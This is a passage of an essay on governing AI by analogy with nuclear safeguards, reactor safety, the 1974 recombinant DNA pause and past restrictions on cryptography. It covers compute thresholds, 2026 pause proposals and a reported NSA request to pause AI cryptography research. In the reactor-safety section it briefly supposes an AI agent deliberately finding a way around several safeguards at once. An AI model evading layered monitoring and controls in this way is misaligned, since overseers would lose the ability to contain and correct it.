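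Some people see this history as a reason to abandon international control of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also find a more hopeful lesson in it, because influential people in a country with a monopoly on a decisive weapon seriously considered giving it up. But the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had just shown everyone what the weapon could do, and supporters of a similar plan for AI cannot count on such a clear demonstration.

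### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, an agency that would share civilian nuclear technology while discouraging the spread of weapons. Governments eventually agreed, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Röhrlich points out that Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" initiative also served to make a risky technology respectable and to give the United States a leading role in writing its rules.

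The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, adds that security guarantees reassured countries that might otherwise have felt threatened. Trager thinks arms control rarely succeeds when it limits the most powerful states, and this treaty placed the fewest limits on them.

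The treaty has not stopped proliferation completely. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Some scholars whom Trager cites even argue that sharing civilian technology led countries to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

The IAEA checks compliance through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched when it is at least 20% uranium-235.

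A typical inspection works as follows:

1. The country declares its nuclear material, and each plant records what arrives, what leaves and what remains.
2. Inspectors count the containers, weigh and sample some of them, and compare the results with the records.
3. Seals and cameras show whether anyone moved material between visits.
4. If material is missing and the country cannot explain why, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

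Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. It should have 150 kg left. If inspectors find 149 kg, the difference may be a measurement error, but if they find 141 kg, more than a significant quantity (8 kg) is missing. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors at very large plants depend heavily on cameras and frequent visits.

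Even accurate accounts of declared material also cannot reveal a secret plant. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. The IAEA then drew up a voluntary additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

### Chips in place of plutonium

Anyone who wants to copy this system for AI needs something to count. Model weights are a poor choice because people can copy them perfectly in minutes. Most proposals focus instead on the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large models. Sastry and colleagues made the main case for this approach in 2024, as Hatz explains in her review. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. Most of these come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines that only one Dutch company makes. Since 2022 the United States has restricted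 exports of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times.

The closest equivalent of a significant quantity in AI is a compute threshold. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. A regulator can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 in a little under 100 days.

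Several proposals would build international rules on this foundation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Its drafters expect companies to keep building riskier systems until governments stop them. Others, including Altman and Guterres, want an agency like the IAEA to promote safe use and check compliance. Such an agency could allow development to continue, but it would need access to data centres in countries that distrust each other.

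Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's initiative, proposes that member countries regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict supplies of chips and other essential inputs to non-members. O'Keefe wants to give countries a reason to join as well as a penalty for refusing. The difficulty, which Hatz also raises, is that the countries that already lead in AI would form the club. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could reasonably say the same about a club that grew out of American export controls.

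Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in 2025. They adapted it from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. In their version, a country would not try to dominate the world through superintelligent AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. They hope this would prevent a dangerous race without needing a treaty first.

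This kind of deterrence would be harder to maintain than the nuclear kind. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a rival would have to judge from outside whether a data centre was training a dangerous model. A rival that misjudged could act too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Zaidi and Dafoe also write that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, more add little, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. An AI leader would therefore have less reason to accept a limit than the nuclear powers had.

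### How long a compute threshold lasts

The comparison between chips and plutonium depends on whether a given amount of computation continues to indicate the same level of danger. Early estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed varied widely. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated up to 44 tons. The following year two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, estimated about a pound or two. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium, enriched to 80%, and would have worked with less. Once scientists had measured the relevant properties, however, designers could reduce the amount only so far. Engineers later built centrifuges that were about 50 times as efficient as other methods of separating uranium-235, which made the material easier to produce but did not reduce the amount a bomb needed.

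No one has found a comparable minimum for the computation needed to train an AI system to a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The training run that needed 30,000 chips would then need about 830 for the same length of time. If the significant quantity of plutonium had shrunk as quickly, it would have gone from 8 kg to about 220 grams in two years.

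A model that takes slightly more computation to train than California's threshold today would take less than the European Union's threshold, which is ten times lower, in about 15 months. A regulator could keep lowering its threshold, but each reduction would cover more developers, most of them with models far behind the frontier. If it left the threshold unchanged, it would cover only the models trained with the most computation, which are not necessarily the most capable.

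In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. A law that relied only on a 10^26 threshold would miss those models. Kaplan also said that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation the company used, so public estimates would have misled an inspector. But he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need chips to test new algorithms and to run many copies of a finished model, so chip controls could still slow a country down even if training thresholds fail to identify the most dangerous models.

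Chip controls also do little about models that have already spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, even with help from spies, and then had to produce plutonium for every new weapon. Copying Kimi K3.1 Pro costs almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, acknowledge that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A treaty might still limit the next generation of models, but it would have to take effect before developers published them.

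### The critics and a reply from history

Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She focuses on three comparisons she believes others have neglected: who gives the orders, how people think about safety, and the idea of AI as a new Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Gibbons finds the comparison with AI useful as a warning about concentrated power, since the heads of AI companies can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage directly, a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. She cites a *Foreign Affairs* essay whose two authors argue that releasing a powerful tool the public can use and improve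 has no real counterpart in nuclear weapons.

Gibbons quotes the US energy secretary, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and a commission that advised Congress to fund a similar programme. She wants the government instead to have the space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A government that thinks of AI as a race may also misjudge how close its rival is. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb, but the German programme never got far, and Ord is surprised by how little the Allies did to spy on it.

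AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues against controlling AI like nuclear technology because AI is useful across the economy and easy to copy and modify. The essay accepts that AI might help a country build weapons of mass destruction but compares this help to that of physics graduates, whom nobody regulates like weapons. The comparison is less convincing for individuals. Training a physicist takes years, and teachers and colleagues may notice an alarming interest in weapons, whereas an open-weight model can help someone immediately and in private.

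Some critics object that AI lacks a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich replies that nuclear technology did not come with one either, so diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate it. They settled on rules that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones available. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an early plan for international control, supports her point. It relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel that supposedly could not be used in a bomb, but no such fuel was technically possible. Later, Iran and the United States argued for years over whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy included enriching uranium.

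Röhrlich's reply refutes the claim that AI is too ambiguous to regulate, but the problem of measurement remains. Negotiators could set the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 20% because inspectors can measure enrichment and the same percentage means the same thing every year. They could also set a threshold for AI, but its meaning would change as algorithms improved. An agreement might therefore have to combine a count of chips with regular tests of what models can do, and governments would have to agree on the tests too.

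### What reactor safety offers

Preventing accidents at nuclear power stations is a different task from stopping the spread of weapons, and a country can begin it alone. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead called in October 2026 for AI rules like those for nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before each frontier release.

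A reactor has several barriers between its fuel and the public. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. An AI developer could similarly limit an agent's permissions, monitor its actions, and keep it on computers without internet access.

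Extra layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three barriers fails once in 100 emergencies, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. If the same cause always defeats all three, they fail together once in 100. Reactor designers worry about earthquakes and floods because either could disable several barriers at once. AI developers also have to consider that an agent, unlike melted fuel, might deliberately find a way around several safeguards at once.

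Akhil Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) that AI companies could regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. He thinks government rules remain essential but asks whether companies can act before an accident ruins their reputations. In his view, the largest companies are hostages of one another. If one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may feel free or even compelled to follow, and a disaster at one could discredit them all.

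American reactor operators faced much the same problem after Three Mile Island and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. It inspects its members' plants, shares best practices, and helps train staff. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* quotes a nuclear consultant who says that INPO's oversight goes well beyond the government regulator's. Developments Today's *Safety concerns grow around nuclear startups* reports that membership is voluntary and that every operator had joined until recently, but that several new reactor companies are reluctant to join.

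Their reluctance is a bad sign for self-regulation in AI, where many companies are young and all want to reach the market quickly. The older nuclear operators were mostly electricity companies with their own regional customers, so they lost little by helping each other. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of how one of them tests a model may reveal how it built the model. INPO also works alongside a government regulator that can shut down a reactor. An AI equivalent would probably need similar support, since its members could otherwise leave when its advice became expensive to follow.

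Liability rules modeled on nuclear law could add financial pressure on AI developers. Many countries make a reactor's operator responsible for an accident, limit the total it must pay, and require insurance. Hatz describes a proposal to do the same for AI catastrophes. Insurers would then have a reason to examine developers' precautions. The limit on liability would weaken the pressure on developers, however, because a company would not bear the full cost of a very large disaster.

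### Diplomacy in late 2026

Diplomats have so far agreed on much less than inspectors would need. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

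Nuclear inspectors work from a declared inventory and an agreed unit, and they have a legal right to enter sites. The Paris Call sets no common limits against which an inspector could judge a model, and its phrase "where appropriate" leaves room to argue about when outsiders may test one. The alerts could still help companies learn from each other's failures, as airlines do, but they would not reveal a project whose owner wanted to hide it.

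Even governments that want an agreement can fail to reach one because they disagree about inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes such a disagreement in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Later that year the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. AI offers fewer opportunities for this kind of compromise, because a satellite can photograph a large data centre but cannot show which model is running inside.

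On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The IAEA opened almost four years after Eisenhower's speech, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (October 2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Domestic governance could also support international efforts, since a government that knows which chips and models its own companies have would find it much easier to declare them to others. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) wants experts to start the technical work on verification now, even if a political agreement seems unlikely, so that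 negotiators have methods ready if governments change their minds.

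## Attempts to restrain research itself: genetic engineering and encryption

Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count chips, but they can't measure dangerous knowledge in a comparable way. Biologists nevertheless paused some of their own genetic engineering research in 1974, then resumed it under rules they had helped to write. From the 1970s to about 2000, the US government tried to restrain cryptography, the science of secret codes, and mostly failed. In late 2026, AI companies and officials faced versions of both problems.

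### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Pollack feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

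The following year, researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that it has "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut in the same way. Joining DNA had been slow, specialised work, and the enzyme made it much easier. Scientists who heard the first results at a conference in June 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

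- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell

The committee also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines. No law required anyone to comply. Many scientists disliked the request, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that the moratorium was "universally observed". They could vouch only for open science, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering, and no outsider could check its laboratories.

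### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They had very little evidence about the risks. Fredrickson explains that the experiments that looked most dangerous would also eventually show whether they were dangerous. James Watson, who had joined the call for a pause, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists how courts might hold them liable for an accident and how government agencies might regulate their work. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement themselves.

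On the last morning they overwhelmingly agreed to resume work "with appropriate safeguards", and only four or five people voted against the final statement. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* identifies two principles behind it. Scientists should plan containment as part of each experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. The meeting's most significant outcome, according to *CRISPR as agent*, was a set of four levels of physical containment:

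| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, and lower air pressure in the laboratory so that air flows inwards |
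| High | Work that could produce a serious disease | Air locks, showers, and treatment of waste and outgoing air |

The scientists added biological containment, which Sydney Brenner of Cambridge promoted at the meeting. They would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably do no harm. For one class of experiments, NIH later required that no more than about one in 100 million of the bacteria should survive. The scientists also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous disease-causing organisms.

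### How the rules became funding conditions

The day after the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in 1976 and required each funded institution to set up a biosafety committee to oversee the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

The NIH guidelines have never had the force of regulation. But as *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains, an institution that takes any federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, whoever funds it. A university that let one professor ignore the rules could therefore put other professors' grants at risk. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed, partly because the guidelines were working.

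NIH did not relax the rules much until the end of 1978. By then scientists had evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The revised guidelines moved the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. NIH exempted more kinds of experiment over the following years. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health from millions of them.

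The rules on genetic engineering became looser as evidence accumulated, whereas limits on X-rays became stricter. The biologists began cautiously and could change the rules as they learned more, which is close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. The absence of accidents does not show that containment prevented any, because the feared organisms may never have been dangerous.

### Why the pause held

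Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Most of the American laboratories depended on grants from NIH, which also funded some European ones. The pause was also fairly easy to comply with, because it lasted just over seven months, it covered only two kinds of experiment, and everyone expected research to resume.

The scientists also had little money at stake, though this was beginning to change. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Within about two years of Asilomar, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. They used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it,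 even though the university depended on NIH grants.

Biologists have managed other pauses since. In January 2012, flu researchers paused experiments on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread among mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld new funding from some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Both pauses covered a narrow field in which research depended heavily on public money.

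Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubted that the same approach would work for newer disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells, because economic self-interest and conflicts over religion and ethics had become much stronger and opponents had already organised. Economic self-interest is also a strong obstacle in AI. Investors and customers pay for most frontier models, so no public agency could stop a developer by withholding a grant.

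### The people and questions left out

Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it. Yi describes later critics who similarly complained that the meeting treated a social question as a technical one and excluded people whom the technology might affect. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, which people now hold up as a model, rather than any particular rule.

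Berg and Singer reply that the organisers deliberately left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people because they had little time and such uses were speculative. The meeting was not secret either, since 16 journalists attended, by Cobb's (2025) count in *Money and murder*. Their reply is reasonable for a three-day meeting about an immediate hazard, but it is a weaker defence of Asilomar as a general model, because experts who set the agenda can keep postponing the questions they find hardest.

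Members of the public could handle technical questions when consulted. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, most of whom were not scientists. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the work with some extra precautions. NIH policy now requires each biosafety committee to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the local community.

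Altering human embryos was a distant prospect in 1975. By 2015, researchers had CRISPR, a fairly cheap tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. Scientists at an international meeting that year said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before the technique was safe and had broad public support. *Trust in Science* (2017) compared the 1974 pause with proposals to ban this kind of editing.

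In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to keep fathers with HIV from infecting their children. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. In 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium on creating gene-edited children.

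The professional norm did not stop He, who had a small team, cheap tools and little supervision. It made it easy for scientists and officials to condemn him afterwards, but most of the world learned of the experiment only after the girls had been born.

### The dispute over cryptography research

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, so it has reasons both to break codes and to strengthen them. From 1954, the United States classed encryption as a munition, and exporting it without permission was a crime. For years this caused little conflict, because few people outside government worked on encryption.

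In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In the new method, each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Soon afterwards, three researchers at MIT devised a practical version called RSA. It relied on the fact that a computer could multiply two very large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knew a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the two numbers from the result.

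In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main professional society of electrical engineers that publishing cryptography research could break the export law. Stanford's lawyers took the warning seriously enough that Hellman presented two students' results himself at a conference that October, because the university could more easily defend a professor in court than a student. The following year the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, was trying to patent, but withdrew it after protests.

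The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended voluntary review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request changes but not order them. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. Some authors took part, but researchers went on publishing and the field grew quickly. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency had found the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s. The agency kept their work secret until 1997, but that did not stop others from discovering the same ideas independently.

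### Weak keys and the Clipper chip

Export controls affected encryption products more than research papers. In the early 1990s American companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits (ones and zeros), which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. The US government's standard for unclassified data used 56 bits, which allows 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in less than three days and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

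In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would provide stronger encryption in telephones but let the police listen. It was to work as follows:

1. The maker gave each chip its own key, and two government agencies each stored half of it.
2. The chip encrypted a call and sent along a block of data that identified the chip.
3. Police with a court order could use that block to find out which chip it was, get both halves of its key and decrypt the call.

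The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the third step. The receiving chip checked the identifying data with only 16 bits, so a user could try random blocks until a false one passed, usually within an hour. Privacy groups and technology companies already opposed the chip because it made surveillance easier, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap. The administration had given up on the chip by 1996.

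The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. Printed books were exempt from the export rules, so Zimmermann's supporters published the program's code as a book, which people in other countries could scan back into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeals court ruled similarly in another case in 2000. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Before the appeals court ruled, the government had already moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and removed most of the remaining export limits in January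 2000.

### Why knowledge and code escape control

Unlike stealing plutonium, copying a program leaves the original in place and may leave no trace. Restrictions in one country also fail when people elsewhere can make the same discovery. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The physicists who tried to keep fission research secret also faced the problem of independent discovery, but anyone who learned their ideas still needed uranium and large factories, whereas PGP's users needed only an ordinary computer.

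Secrecy also creates a particular problem in cryptography. Experts trust a cipher largely because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so a government that restricts this research may leave its own citizens with undiscovered weaknesses. The export rules directly created such a weakness. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick a browser into using them.

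The controls did, however, keep encryption in ordinary software weaker for much of the 1990s, which probably gave intelligence agencies several years of easier access. A government that wants only a delay may consider that a success.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

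The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the pause would allow time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety research will take. Lifland expects it to need many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country could not provide enough time.

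By then Anthropic had delayed one training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no safety incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

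The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continued, so much of the work that leads to more capable models did not stop. The estimate depends on many uncertain assumptions, but the reasoning is sound. The biologists in 1974 stopped the experiments that worried them most and asked every laboratory to do the same, whereas Anthropic postponed one step in its own work while its competitors carried on.

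Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. This is closer to the Asilomar rules, because scientists could study a new model before using it for riskier work. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, which Lifland expects would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Amodei wants a law to require waiting periods for every frontier developer, which would give a government the kind of leverage NIH had through its grants.

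### The reported request to pause cryptography research

On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the labs to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

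The companies confirmed the discoveries but did not mention a request to pause. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they said each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

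Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that open scrutiny makes encryption stronger and that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

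The 1970s dispute supports much of this argument. British mathematicians and American academics discovered public-key cryptography independently, and now two companies have independently found weaknesses in widely used codes. A third team may well find them too. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would not prevent Chinese researchers from making the same discoveries.

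The NSA's reported request went further than its demands in the 1970s, when it mainly tried to control publication. It would also be easier to enforce, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret and a few executives can decide to stop a project. Hellman and his colleagues needed to publish to advance their careers, and they could appeal to academic freedom. The public would also know less about the outcome. The 1981 committee published its recommendations, so critics could respond to them. VandeHei, who approves of the current cooperation, nevertheless compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

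The research also differs in content. Diffie and Hellman had invented a way to protect messages, so suppressing their paper would have deprived the public of better security. The companies in 2026 found ways to attack systems that people use every day, and publishing the details now could help criminals before anyone has replaced those systems. This risk is a much better reason for secrecy, and Goldwasser accepts it. The secrecy would also be temporary, because the findings become less dangerous as organisations adopt the new standards. Secrecy cannot protect messages that attackers have already intercepted and stored to decrypt later.

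The need for computing power may also make this research easier to contain than PGP was. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computation. If an attack needs a large data centre, a government can restrict who runs it even after the mathematics becomes known. But containment would become harder if someone found a more efficient method, and the companies have already progressed much faster than they expected.

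## The view that AI differs in kind because it acts on its own

Plutonium, medicines and encryption programs do nothing until someone uses them, so governing them has mostly meant deciding who may use them and how. Once a person starts an AI agent, it takes many steps without anyone deciding each one. Some people think this difference is so important that no earlier technology is a safe guide to governing AI, an argument that predates today's AI agents by decades.

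### Wiener and Good

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. The program chose moves by giving numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. It then compared its wins with its losses and adjusted the weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

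Wiener worried more about speed and incomplete instructions than about hostile machines. A machine may finish a task long before anyone understands its method. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concludes that people who use "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere" had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

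Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, published a reply in the same journal a few months later. He said that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Samuel was right that every move followed from his program and its past games. But Wiener's warning requires only that a programmer cannot work out in advance what will follow, and Samuel's loss to his own program shows that he could not.

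The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of machines that design machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes him as saying that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". We can't tell from Good's argument how fast the explosion would be, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

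Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to the writer James Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

### The present versions

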